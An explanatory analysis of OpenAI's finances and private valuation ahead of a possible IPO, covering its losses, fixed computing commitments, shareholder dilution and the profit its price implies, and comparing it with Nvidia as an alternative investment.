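OpenAI's defenders compare its losses to the cost of building a factory, which a company pays before it makes any sales. The leaked accounts partly support this comparison. Serving customers cost $7.5 billion in 2025, which left OpenAI more than $5.5 billion of its revenue before research, marketing and administration. Without research and development, its operating loss would have been only $1.7 billion.

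Unlike a factory, which can produce goods for decades, an AI model may fall behind its rivals within months. Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's strong third quarter partly to new models, according to Dina. If OpenAI needs a constant supply of new models to keep its revenue, research is a running cost that it must keep paying even after the business matures.

For the losses to pay off, revenue has to grow faster than costs. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, argues that revenue follows computing capacity. Capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. She believes more capacity would have brought in customers even sooner. But revenue per gigawatt was roughly $10 billion in all three years. The figures show that OpenAI could sell whatever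 capacity it had, but they don't show whether each unit of capacity was becoming more profitable.

According to OpenAI's accounts, its operating loss fell from 237% of revenue in 2024 to 160% in 2025. Costs rose by about $2.30 for every extra dollar of revenue in 2025, and by about $1.24, excluding stock pay, between the second and third quarters of 2026. This is a big improvement, but the loss in dollars will only start to shrink when that figure drops below $1.

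Computing also has to get cheaper. OpenAI says that better hardware and algorithms are cutting the cost of each token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The cost of serving customers fell from 72% of revenue in 2024 to 57% in 2025. That implies a gross margin (the share of revenue left after that cost) of 43% for 2025, below the 48% that OpenAI had projected, according to Tunguz. Competition can also force OpenAI to pass the savings on to customers. Its "aggressive price cuts" in 2026 helped revenue in the third quarter but reduced the money it received for each token.

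Finally, OpenAI has to keep its customers. Friar expects AI to turn from a novelty into a habit, which would make usage more predictable. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying customers, up from more than 900 million users and 50 million subscribers in March. The share of customers who still pay after a year would be a better test of retention, but neither Friar's essay nor the March announcement gives it. Business customers seem willing to switch providers, so OpenAI could quickly lose those it has gained. Rolfes wrote in April that OpenAI had lost coding and enterprise customers to Anthropic, but by the third quarter OpenAI's enterprise revenue had doubled.

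### Fixed bills and uncertain revenue

Rolfes mainly objects that OpenAI's commitments are fixed while its revenue can vary. He considers the mismatch "manageable when growth accelerates" and a threat to the company's existence when it doesn't.

OpenAI's 2027 forecast is for $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion in cash burn. If revenue were 20% lower, at $84 billion, and OpenAI couldn't reduce its spending, its cash burn would rise by about half, to $61 billion.

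Friar had already replied in January that OpenAI builds flexibility into its contracts and commits money in stages as demand appears, so that it doesn't lock in "more of the future than the market has earned". Rolfes says the contracts do not adjust downward. Outsiders can't settle this because the contracts are confidential, but an S-1 should help by setting out the company's main obligations. People inside OpenAI reportedly disagreed too, with Friar worried about paying for future computing if growth didn't pick up. She and Altman jointly called reports of a disagreement "ridiculous".

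Some of Rolfes's evidence is out of date. He noted that OpenAI's payments to Oracle, at $60 billion a year from 2027, would exceed its projected net revenue for that year, which his chart puts at $53 billion. The forecast is now about $105 billion, and Tunguz assumes that the Oracle payments will start at $25 billion while the data centres are still opening.

The mismatch between OpenAI's commitments and its revenue is harder to dismiss later in the decade. Tunguz's schedule has OpenAI paying suppliers $295 billion for computing in 2030, when the company forecasts revenue of $350 billion. That would leave only $55 billion for staff, marketing and everything else. To make much money that year, OpenAI would need cheaper computing or smaller commitments than Tunguz assumes. If all of the computing went on serving customers, OpenAI would need revenue of $983 billion, almost three times its forecast,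 to reach its target gross margin of 70%, though this overstates the problem because a lot of computing goes to research.

### Amazon, Uber and WeWork

People who defend unprofitable companies often point to Amazon and Uber, which both lost money before becoming large, profitable businesses. Amazon lost about $6 million on sales of about $16 million in 1996, the year before its IPO, and made its first full-year profit in 2003. Uber had an operating loss of about $3 billion on revenue of $11 billion in 2018, the year before it listed, and made its first annual operating profit in 2023.

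OpenAI's losses are much heavier than Amazon's or Uber's were. Amazon lost about 37 cents per dollar of sales and Uber 27 cents, compared with $1.35 for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, including stock pay. Amazon's accumulated losses peaked at about $3 billion, and OpenAI now loses more than that in a single quarter. Amazon and Uber could also grow more cheaply, because Amazon's customers usually paid before it had to pay its suppliers, and Uber's drivers brought their own cars.

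The office company WeWork had a problem more like OpenAI's. It signed long leases on buildings and rented out desks on short terms. In 2018 its revenue doubled to $1.8 billion, but it lost $1.9 billion. By mid-2019 it owed about $47 billion in future rent. Investors balked, and WeWork cancelled its IPO that year. It went public through a merger in 2021, after the pandemic had emptied its offices. It went bankrupt in 2023, still struggling to pay for its old leases.

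OpenAI's basic business is healthier than WeWork's was. WeWork spent more than 80 cents of every dollar it earned on running its buildings, while OpenAI spent 57 cents on serving customers. But fast growth did not protect WeWork once revenue fell short of its fixed bills, and neither did renting buildings instead of owning them. OpenAI also prefers "partnering rather than owning," which Friar presents as discipline, but this reduces the risk only if OpenAI can get out of the contracts.

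### How the losses could dilute a shareholder

A company that burns cash needs new funding. If it sells new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. An existing shareholder's stake after the sale equals the old stake multiplied by V / (V + M), where V is the company's value before the sale and M is the money it raises.

In its current private funding round, OpenAI is asking for a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. Suppose an investor owns 1% and OpenAI sells enough shares at that price to cover the $85 billion in cash it is forecast to burn in 2026 and 2027. The stake shrinks to 1% × 1,250 / 1,335, or about 0.94%. If OpenAI later earns a $100 billion profit, the investor's part of it is $936 million instead of $1 billion.

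The investor's stake is worth $12.5 billion both before and after the sale, because the investor then owns 0.94% of a company with an extra $85 billion in cash. The investor loses money later if OpenAI spends that cash on something worth less than it cost.

Dilution gets worse when the share price falls. If OpenAI had to raise the same $85 billion at half the valuation, the 1% stake would drop to 0.88%. This could happen, because companies tend to need money most when investors have lost confidence in them. If OpenAI covered the whole $278 billion projected for 2026 to 2030 by selling shares at $1.25 trillion, the stake would fall to about 0.82%. Stock pay, worth about $10 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, would dilute shareholders by another 0.8% annually at the same valuation.

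The two-year example is harsher than what an IPO buyer would face. OpenAI has already raised the money for its 2026 spending, and its cash reserves could cover the cash it is forecast to burn in 2027. Friar also wants to rely less on selling shares and more on loans. Borrowing avoids dilution, but loans are expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, and lenders have to be paid before shareholders get anything.

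## What the $852 billion valuation assumes

A company with heavy losses can still be a good investment if its shares are cheap enough. OpenAI's were not cheap in March 2026, when investors valued the company at about 65 times its 2025 revenue. They were paying for profits that OpenAI might earn in the 2030s, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how large those profits would have to be to justify that price.

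### How one share price becomes a headline value

In a private funding round, the company and its new investors agree on a price for each new share. The headline, or post-money, valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. If a company with 90 shares sells 10 new ones at $10 each, it raises $100 and is valued at $1,000, although nobody has offered $1,000 for the whole company. OpenAI's March investors committed $122 billion for about 14% of the company, and the valuation applies the same share price to the other 86%.

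A listed company's market value is calculated the same way, but its shareholders can push the price down by selling if they think it is too high. Most holders of private shares can't sell easily, which is why Rolfes calls private valuations "administered prices". The March price also came from a small group of investors. Amazon put up $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing and chips to OpenAI, therefore provided about two-thirds of the money. A supplier can accept a high share price more easily than other investors because some of its money comes back as orders.

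A headline value can also be too high because new shares carry rights that older shares lack. A common one, a liquidation preference, lets investors take their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company. Suppose the company in the example sells itself for $500. Without a preference, each of the 100 shares is worth $5. With one, the new investors take back their $100, leaving $4.44 for each of the other 90 shares. This protection made the new shares worth more than the ordinary ones from the start, so multiplying their $10 price by all 100 shares overstates the company's value.

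Some late investors also negotiate a ratchet, which gives them extra shares if the IPO price falls below an agreed level, reducing everyone else's percentage of the company. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, notes that the terms of OpenAI's autumn funding round are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether it included a ratchet. People who buy in an IPO normally get ordinary shares without one.

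The valuation also includes money that Amazon may not have to pay. Amazon owes $35 billion of its $50 billion investment only if OpenAI lists or reaches a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the post-money valuation would be $817 billion, at the same price per share. The condition also makes the deal safer for Amazon, which can keep most of its money until one of those events happens. If Amazon's price was fixed in March and OpenAI listed at $1.25 trillion, the $35 billion would buy shares worth about $51 billion. An investor with such an option may agree to a higher headline price than one who has to pay everything at once.

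### From the price to the profit

Assuming no dividends and no new shares, an investor who wants a return of *r* a year for *n* years needs the company's value to grow from *V* to *V* × (1 + *r*)^*n*. Dividing that future value by a price-earnings ratio (market value divided by yearly profit) gives the yearly profit OpenAI would need by then.

For investors to earn 10% a year for ten years, OpenAI's value has to grow from $852 billion to about $2.2 trillion. If investors then pay 25 times earnings, the company needs a yearly profit of about $88 billion. At the autumn round's price of $1.25 trillion, the same assumptions require a value of $3.24 trillion and a yearly profit of about $130 billion.

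| Assumptions | Profit needed from $852bn | Profit needed from $1.25tn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year, ten years, 25 times earnings | $88bn | $130bn |
| Return of 15% a year instead | $138bn | $202bn |
| 15 times earnings instead | $147bn | $216bn |
| 35 times earnings instead | $63bn | $93bn |
| Five years instead of ten | $55bn | $81bn |
| 2% more shares every year | $108bn | $158bn |

The multiple affects the profit needed as much as the return does. It depends on how fast investors expect the company to grow after the ten years, so assuming 35 times earnings in 2036 also means assuming that OpenAI will still be growing quickly then. Waiting only five years lowers the profit needed, but OpenAI would have to earn it in about 2031, soon after the years when it expects some of its largest cash losses. Stock pay alone could add about 0.8% to the share count each year, and new funding would add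 more, so the last row is probably more realistic than the first.

The most valuable American companies already earn this much. The five worth more than $2.5 trillion have average revenue of $400 billion and profits of over $100 billion, a margin of about 25%, according to *Unpacking an OpenAI IPO*, an essay by the early-stage investment firm Tusk Ventures. At the same margin, OpenAI would need revenue of about $354 billion to justify the March price and $519 billion to justify the autumn one. Its revenue, which it expects to be $35 billion in 2026, would have to grow by 26% a year for ten years to reach the first figure and 31% a year to reach the second. Amazon grew by about 27% a year between 2009 and 2019, from $25 billion to $280 billion.

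OpenAI forecasts revenue of $350 billion as early as 2030. The March price doesn't require it to beat that forecast, and the revenue could arrive several years late. The profit margin is harder to reach, because OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue and would have to keep 25 cents instead.

Tusk Ventures is much more pessimistic because it assumes a higher entry price, a higher required return and less time. It starts with a $1 trillion IPO, adds a 30% jump on the first day, and then requires a return of 25% a year for three years. OpenAI would then have to be worth $2.54 trillion in 2029. At 13 times sales, that would require revenue of $195 billion, 56% more than the $125 billion OpenAI was projecting for that year. With a 10% annual return, the required revenue falls to about $133 billion, close to the projection. OpenAI has since raised its forecasts.

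The essay also adds OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of computing commitments to the value the company has to reach, which raises the revenue it needs to $260 billion or more. This counts some costs twice, because OpenAI will pay for the computing out of future revenue, and a low multiple of sales already reflects the thin profits that result.

### PitchBook's estimate of the cash required

*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) estimates that to justify an $852 billion valuation, OpenAI would need $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow in 2030. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after investing in equipment and buildings. The estimate discounts future cash by 10% a year, because investors could earn a return elsewhere while they wait, and assumes that free cash flow grows by 3% a year forever after 2030.

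The middle of his range is $100 billion. A business that produces that much in 2030 and then grows by 3% a year is worth 100 × 1.03 / (0.10 − 0.03), or about $1.47 trillion, at the end of 2030. Discounted over five years at 10%, that is $914 billion, or $62 billion more than the March valuation. The difference leaves some room for the cash OpenAI burns before 2030.

The free cash flow OpenAI would need in 2030 to justify the valuation depends heavily on its growth afterwards and the return investors require. Under Rolfes's assumptions of 3% growth and a 10% annual return, it would need about $93 billion, ignoring earlier cash burn. If free cash flow grew by 15% a year until 2035 before slowing to 3%, $57 billion would be enough. If growth still fell to 3% straight after 2030 but investors wanted 12% a year because OpenAI is risky, it would need about $131 billion. Growth of 3% seems low for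 a company that expects to be growing fast in 2030, and a 10% return also seems low for one this uncertain.

Rolfes compares the requirement with his forecast that free cash flow would be negative $10 billion to $30 billion in 2030, on revenue of $90 billion to $120 billion. That forecast is outdated because he based it on the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI now expects to reach that revenue in 2027. In July, he projected that free cash flow would fall to about minus $110 billion in 2028 and that OpenAI would break even around 2030. Breaking even would still leave it about $100 billion short of what he thinks the March price requires.

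Gross margin is another weak point in the estimate. Rolfes uses 33% and calculates that OpenAI needs 42% to break even on revenue of $100 billion. The leaked accounts imply that the margin was already 43% in 2025, perhaps because they treat the cost of serving free users differently. At that margin, OpenAI would break even at about $100 billion of revenue in Rolfes's model. But OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 on slightly more revenue, so the model probably leaves out some of the growth in research and infrastructure spending.

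The valuation of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also assumes high revenue. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. Rolfes gives a range of $380 billion to $700 billion for OpenAI. The upper figure is so high because he allows for OpenAI keeping only 15% of its revenue as free cash flow.

### The business-quality score

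PitchBook also rates AI companies out of ten. Each company's rating is a weighted average of five scores (Rolfes, 2026, *Ranking the AI Giants*).

| What PitchBook scores | Weight | What earns a 10 | OpenAI in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital efficiency | 20% | Annualised revenue of over half the capital raised, and positive free cash flow | 4 |
| Revenue quality | 25% | 80% of revenue from businesses, on multiyear contracts, with existing customers spending over 40% more each year | 5 |
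| Computing independence | 15% | Fully owned infrastructure | 5 |
| Governance | 20% | A simple structure, ready for an IPO | 4 |
| Durable advantages | 20% | Several advantages that reinforce one another | 6 |

OpenAI's average score is 4.8. Rolfes divides the $852 billion valuation by this score to get $177.5 billion per point, compared with $15.1 billion for Databricks, and concludes that OpenAI's price no longer reflects the quality of the business. OpenAI ranked fourth of five in June, ahead of Safe Superintelligence, a research startup without revenue, although Morningstar, PitchBook's parent company, told ordinary investors that OpenAI came last among its peers. In July OpenAI's score fell to 4.53, but it rose to third because the score of Musk's xAI fell further.

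Price per point is a poor measure of value. Dividing a valuation by a score out of ten doesn't account for a company's size, so almost any very large company will look expensive. Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, scored only 2.3, but its $32 billion valuation works out at $13.9 billion per point. That makes it look cheaper than Databricks, which has over $5 billion in annualised revenue.

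Raising money also lowers a company's score. When OpenAI raised $110 billion in February, the first part of the March total, its annualised revenue stayed at $20 billion, so revenue per dollar of capital fell from 0.31 to 0.11. Its overall score dropped by 0.4 points, although the business hadn't changed and had much more cash. The higher valuation then made the price per point look even worse.

Many of the inputs are judgements or estimates. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI's existing customers spend 115% as much after a year, but says this could be off by 15 percentage points either way. Rolfes tried other weights and OpenAI's overall score barely moved, which shows the weights matter little but doesn't test the individual scores being weighted. The published numbers also don't always agree. In April, Rolfes wrote that OpenAI had scored 4.2 overall and 3 for governance in March, but the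 March report gives 4.8 and 4. The one-point difference in governance would explain only 0.2 of the 0.6-point gap in the overall score.

Rolfes acknowledges that companies score lower the more they resemble a pure AI lab. The top scorer, Databricks, is mainly a data company. The scorecard is more useful as a list of OpenAI's weaknesses than as evidence of what its shares are worth. In June, Rolfes said he would be neutral on the stock if the S-1 met any two of four conditions, including a gross margin above 40% and more than half of revenue from businesses and developers. By November, Friar was putting the business share of revenue at about half, according to Ehsan.

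### The case for paying the price

ARK Invest, which owns OpenAI shares, has made one of the boldest public forecasts for AI developers. In April 2024, when OpenAI was valued at $86 billion, ARK's chief futurist, Brett Winton, told Fortune (2024) that developers of large AI models could be worth a total of $16 trillion by 2030. To return 10% a year from the $852 billion valuation, OpenAI would have to be worth about $1.25 trillion by early 2030, less than 8% of Winton's total. Private investors bought in at that $1.25 trillion valuation only seven months after the March round.

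Winton has been right about the direction so far. But he did not explain in the interview how he got to $16 trillion, and ARK earns fees from funds that hold OpenAI. At 25 times earnings, his total would require yearly profits of $640 billion, more than the five American giants in the Tusk Ventures essay would together earn at $100 billion each. Cheap models and strong competition could give the public most of the benefits of AI while its developers earn far less.

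The most detailed defence of the price comes from Rolfes, who is sceptical of it. In July he set out what would justify $1 trillion, based on annualised revenue:

- At 34 times revenue, OpenAI's multiple at the time, it needed $29 billion.
- At 20.5 times, Anthropic's multiple, it needed $49 billion.
- At 15 times, which he considered normal for a mature technology platform, it needed $67 billion.

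OpenAI had about $25 billion in revenue, and he thought it might take 12 to 18 months to reach $49 billion. The company told investors it had reached roughly $50 billion by the end of September. If both figures use the same definition of revenue, OpenAI met the middle condition in under three months.

Rolfes also made a correction in OpenAI's favour. An earlier comparison had put its multiple 66% higher than Anthropic's, but he found that most of the gap arose because Anthropic reported gross revenue, which includes money that goes to its sales partners, while OpenAI reported net revenue.

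In October he put OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion, when it was reportedly seeking $1.43 trillion. PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI had to reach its goal of $70 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year to close the gap between the two valuations. OpenAI's own forecast makes that look unlikely, because the nearly $13 billion it expects in the fourth quarter is hardly more than it would take in if revenue stayed at September's level. Unless the forecast is cautious, OpenAI will miss the goal by a long way.

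### From $852 billion to $1.25 trillion

Investors initiated the autumn fundraising. In mid-September they proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI believed it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. The company cited its latest models and demand for its coding tool, Codex. It then sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, six people familiar with the fundraising told the Financial Times.

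*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by 2 November OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it sought and the valuation had dropped to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November. Friar confirmed the valuation on television but denied that OpenAI had ever asked for more, and said the higher figure had started with a media report. That denial contradicts the Financial Times' sources and two investors who put the original request at $1.5 trillion.

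OpenAI lowered its target to as much as $20 billion, but by 1 December it still had only the $11 billion and had given investors more time. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, Faisal reports. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) reports that investors were most concerned about valuation, followed by OpenAI's ability to raise cash.

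A share bought in March at the $852 billion valuation had gained about 47% at the $1.25 trillion valuation. These valuations are comparable because the first includes the money raised in March and the second excludes the new money, so both cover roughly the same shares. Dina's article describes $1.5 trillion as roughly double the previous valuation, but it uses the $730 billion valuation from before the March money came in. For a March investor, the gain at $1.5 trillion would have been about 76%.

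The final price was also slightly above what investors had first proposed. OpenAI's real difficulty was finding enough buyers at that price.

### What weak demand tells an individual

Large investors usually see more of a private company's accounts than the public does, and they can negotiate better terms. If they hesitate at $1.25 trillion, individuals have reason to be wary of paying that much for ordinary shares. The investors who did buy are not entirely reassuring either. SoftBank already had a large stake in OpenAI, and a new round at a higher price raises the reported value of that stake.

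The lack of interest from wealthy clients is a change from March, when individuals had invested three times as much as OpenAI originally wanted from them. But the evidence of this lack of interest comes from a single adviser, whose clients may not be typical.

Investors also had reasons to hold back that had little to do with OpenAI's prospects. Technology shares had fallen sharply, and Nvidia's had dropped 21% in a month by the time the first $11 billion arrived. Anthropic was about to list, which would give investors shares in an AI company that they could sell on any trading day. Many could also wait for OpenAI's S-1 and buy in the IPO with better information.

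Weak demand might help individual investors by lowering the offer price. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves.

### What the higher price does to the April arguments

Commentators who warned against OpenAI in April were judging it at $852 billion. If the company is worth $2.21 trillion in ten years, someone who invested at that valuation in March earns 10% a year before dilution, while someone who pays $1.25 trillion earns 5.9%. If Rolfes's cash requirement for 2030 rises in line with the price, it goes from around $100 billion to between $139 billion and $154 billion, or 40% to 44% of the revenue OpenAI forecasts for that year.

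But OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its valuation. In March its revenue was $2 billion a month, so its valuation was about 35 times annualised revenue. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion and annualised revenue of $50 billion, the multiple was 25. This made the argument that OpenAI is too expensive for its sales weaker in the autumn than in April, although the argument about its losses was stronger because OpenAI now expected to burn far more cash in 2026.

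An IPO at $1 trillion, reportedly the lowest price Altman would consider in June, would reduce the profit OpenAI needs in ten years for investors to earn a 10% return to about $104 billion. The autumn investors would lose about a fifth of their investment at that price, unless their terms protect them. If they have a ratchet, they would receive extra shares, which would dilute the other shareholders and offset part of the discount.

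## The Motley Fool's advice and the comparison with Nvidia

Investors who doubt OpenAI's price can put their money somewhere else. David Jagielski gave that advice in April 2026 in an article for the Motley Fool, an American investment publisher whose articles also appear on Nasdaq.com. His alternative was Nvidia, whose chips do much of the computing behind AI. He made three points:

- OpenAI has no profit and may not make one for years.
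- It has shown little lasting advantage over its rivals.
- Nvidia had earned $121 billion in its last four quarters and was worth $4.3 trillion, so its shares cost about 36 times earnings.

He concluded that proven companies were the better purchase.

The article may not be a reply to Friar's 8 April promise of IPO shares. OpenAI had already sold shares to individuals in a March funding round, and Friar had talked to Axios about wider access on the day it closed. Jagielski's case doesn't depend on the promise, because an allocation only benefits investors if the shares are a good investment.

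### Judging a company without a profit

Jagielski is right about the losses. OpenAI's own plans don't show substantial profits until about 2030. But shareholders can do very well before a company makes a profit. Amazon sold shares at $18 in its 1997 IPO, or $1.50 after adjusting for the share splits of the next two years. An investor who waited for its first full-year profit, reported in early 2004, would have paid around $50 a share, more than thirty times the adjusted IPO price.

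Amazon is a favorable example because it survived. Pets.com, an online pet shop, was also losing money when it went public in February 2000, and it closed nine months later. A lack of profit makes the outcome more uncertain, and whether investors should accept that uncertainty depends on the share price.

OpenAI has no earnings and therefore no price-earnings ratio, but revenue allows a rough comparison with Nvidia. Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter, multiplied by four, come to $463 billion, and its market value in early December was about 7 times that. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation in the autumn round was 25 times its annualised revenue.

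That comparison still makes OpenAI look less expensive relative to Nvidia than it is. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue as gross profit, while OpenAI kept 43% in 2025. Investors therefore pay roughly $10 for each dollar of Nvidia's yearly gross profit and $58 for each dollar of OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure would be somewhat lower if its margin has improved this year.

OpenAI's growth could justify part of the difference. It expects revenue to triple in 2027. If its gross profit also tripled and Nvidia's stayed the same, OpenAI would still cost about twice as much as Nvidia per dollar of gross profit. But Nvidia is growing quickly too. Its revenue in the quarter to 25 October was 103% higher than a year earlier, so the two don't fit the usual contrast between a mature, profitable company and a young, fast-growing one very well.

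### Whether OpenAI has a lasting advantage

A company has a lasting advantage if it can keep its customers, and charge them well above cost, after rivals have copied its product. The best evidence that OpenAI has such an advantage comes from consumers. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third between March and the autumn, while its paying customers nearly doubled. If OpenAI counted paying customers the same way both times, the share of users who pay rose from under 6% to about 8%.

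People have reasons to stay with a chatbot they know. The name is familiar, the service may have stored their past conversations, and few people enjoy comparing software. But these reasons are weaker than those for staying on a social network, where leaving means losing touch with friends. A ChatGPT user can try a rival's free version in a minute and keep using both. OpenAI also earns little per user so far. Its third-quarter revenue, including sales to businesses, was less than $3 a month for each weekly user.

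The evidence is less favourable among businesses. OpenAI has recovered from the loss of business customers that Rolfes described in April, but Anthropic still had higher total revenue in the third quarter. The recovery only partly addresses Jagielski's argument, because Anthropic or Google can also use new models and price cuts to win customers back.

More recent news also supports Jagielski. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Companies often set internal targets above the forecasts they give investors, so OpenAI may still reach the nearly $13 billion it told investors to expect. But a company whose customers are unlikely to leave should find its revenue easier to predict.

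PitchBook's scorecard is more favorable to OpenAI, which scores best in the category of durable advantages, but gross margins are a stricter test. Nvidia can charge about four times what its products cost to make, while OpenAI charged less than twice its cost of serving customers in 2025 and has since cut prices.

Jagielski's premise that customers switch easily between AI developers is therefore overstated for consumers but about right for businesses. If customers do switch easily, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has the same weakness, so an investor who rejects OpenAI for this reason shouldn't simply buy Anthropic instead.

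Nvidia's advantage is not permanent either. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Several of its biggest customers design their own chips, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom.

### Nvidia's profit and price since April

Nvidia's profit has grown so fast that Jagielski's figures are well out of date. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October and $59.7 billion in the quarter before. Its profit for those six months was $125 billion, more than it earned in the full year he cited.

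Meanwhile, Nvidia's shares got cheaper. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a Chinese market report, put the company's value at $3.30 trillion during trading on 4 December, when the shares were down 9.1%. They closed 7.8% lower, which implies a value of about $3.35 trillion.

Calculating a price-earnings ratio requires four quarters of profit. Nvidia's quarterly profit rose from $31.9 billion to $59.7 billion in a year. If profit never fell during that time, it was within that range in each of the two quarters in between, and the total for the latest four quarters was between $189 billion and $244 billion.

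| Nvidia | April 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $4.3tn | about $3.35tn |
| Profit over four quarters | $121bn | $189bn to $244bn |
| Price-earnings ratio | 36 | 14 to 18 |
| Yearly profit needed in ten years | $446bn | $348bn |
| Profit growth needed | 14% a year | 4% to 6% a year |

*The last two rows assume a 10% yearly return and a final price of 25 times earnings, with no dividends or change in the number of shares.*

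Someone who followed Jagielski's advice in April would have lost about 22% by early December, even though Nvidia's business did extremely well. A good company with a record of profits can still be a poor investment if the buyer pays too much. OpenAI's private valuation rose 47% between March and the autumn. These price changes don't prove Jagielski wrong, because most of his readers couldn't buy OpenAI shares directly in April, and those who already owned them could not easily have sold at the higher price. Eight months is also a short time to test advice about long-term investing.

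His case for Nvidia is stronger now than when he made it. At April's price, Nvidia's profit had to grow by 14% a year for a decade to give investors a 10% return. At December's price, it has to grow by only 4% to 6% a year. OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, would have to go from heavy losses to a yearly profit of about $130 billion to give the same return. Nvidia also returns money to its shareholders rather than raising more from them. It paid out $28.1 billion in the latest quarter through dividends and share buybacks, and a full year at that rate would come to more than 3% of its market value.

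A ratio as low as 14 to 18 can also mean that investors expect profit to shrink, and chip makers' shares often look cheapest just before a downturn. If Nvidia's profit halved, the December price would be 27 to 35 times earnings, close to the ratio in Jagielski's article.

Nvidia's past gains don't show how far its shares can still rise. For them to go up tenfold again, the company would have to be worth more than $33 trillion, about what the US economy produces in a year. The shares have also had steep falls, including a loss of about two-thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022.

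### How much a profit record proves

Investors knew less about Nvidia than Jagielski's word "proven" suggests. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* reported that Huang, the company's founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Eight days later, Reuters reported that SEC staff were looking into possible accounting issues at the company. The shares fell 14% that day to $125.53, leaving Nvidia's market value about $2.7 trillion below its October peak, according to Ma's (2026) *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*.

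On 4 December Nvidia missed the deadline for a quarterly report for the first time since 2006. Three days earlier its finance chief, Colette Kress, had told a conference that the company was "well into completing" the report. Nvidia said it had found a material weakness in its internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts reliable. It blamed senior managers for failing to set the right tone and not disclosing relationships as company policy requires (Inquisitr, *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%*, 2026). An earlier opinion on those controls from Nvidia's auditor, PwC, no longer holds, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026).

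Nvidia's price-earnings ratio of 14 to 18 deserves less trust than it would have in April, because it relies on the company's profit figures and Nvidia has just admitted to poor controls. Those figures may still be right. The weakness Nvidia described concerns how managers behaved, and Reuters pointed out that many SEC investigations close without any action.

The episode doesn't favour OpenAI, however. Outsiders learned of Nvidia's problems because a listed company has to file reports by a deadline and explain why if it can't. OpenAI has no such duty yet, so investors can't tell whether its controls are better or worse than Nvidia's were.

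### How an OpenAI failure would reach Nvidia

Jagielski treats the two companies as alternatives, but Nvidia is both a supplier to OpenAI and one of its shareholders.

Nvidia's investment is the smaller of its links to OpenAI. At the autumn valuation, the $30 billion of shares that Nvidia agreed to buy in March would be worth about $44 billion, or 1.3% of Nvidia's market value. If OpenAI collapsed, Nvidia would lose less on those shares than it earns in a quarter. Chip sales could also offset some of that loss. If OpenAI spent the full $30 billion on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $22 billion. If OpenAI then failed completely, Nvidia would lose only about $8 billion overall, while individual shareholders would have no chip profits to offset their losses.

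Chip sales matter much more. Nvidia doesn't publish what it earns from OpenAI, and most of that money comes through companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which buy chips and rent out the computing. A rough estimate can start from OpenAI's computing capacity, which grew by about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. At $35 billion of chips per gigawatt, the benchmark Tunguz used, the additional capacity needed about $45 billion of chips.

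That was about 20% of Nvidia's annual sales at the rate of late 2025, and it would be about 10% at the current rate. Both percentages probably overstate what OpenAI needed from Nvidia that year, because they would be accurate only if every chip was new and came from Nvidia. OpenAI's purchases may have grown since.

Losing a customer that accounts for 10% of sales would reduce Nvidia's operating profit by about 11%, if its other expenses stayed the same. Losing one that accounts for 20% would reduce it by about 22%. Nvidia could avoid some of this loss by selling the chips to other customers, as long as demand exceeded supply.

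The damage would be worse if OpenAI's trouble spread to the companies that build data centres for it. Nvidia's sales to AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter. Some of those cloud companies borrow heavily and depend on a few large customers. If OpenAI stopped paying CoreWeave, for example, CoreWeave would have less money to buy chips to serve any of its customers.

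Nvidia also has large bills, with supply commitments that rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary. At that quarter's rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of Nvidia's cost of goods sold. Faster growth would use up the supplies sooner, but a slump would leave Nvidia with parts and factory capacity it no longer needed. OpenAI's critics worry about the same mismatch between fixed bills and uncertain revenue.

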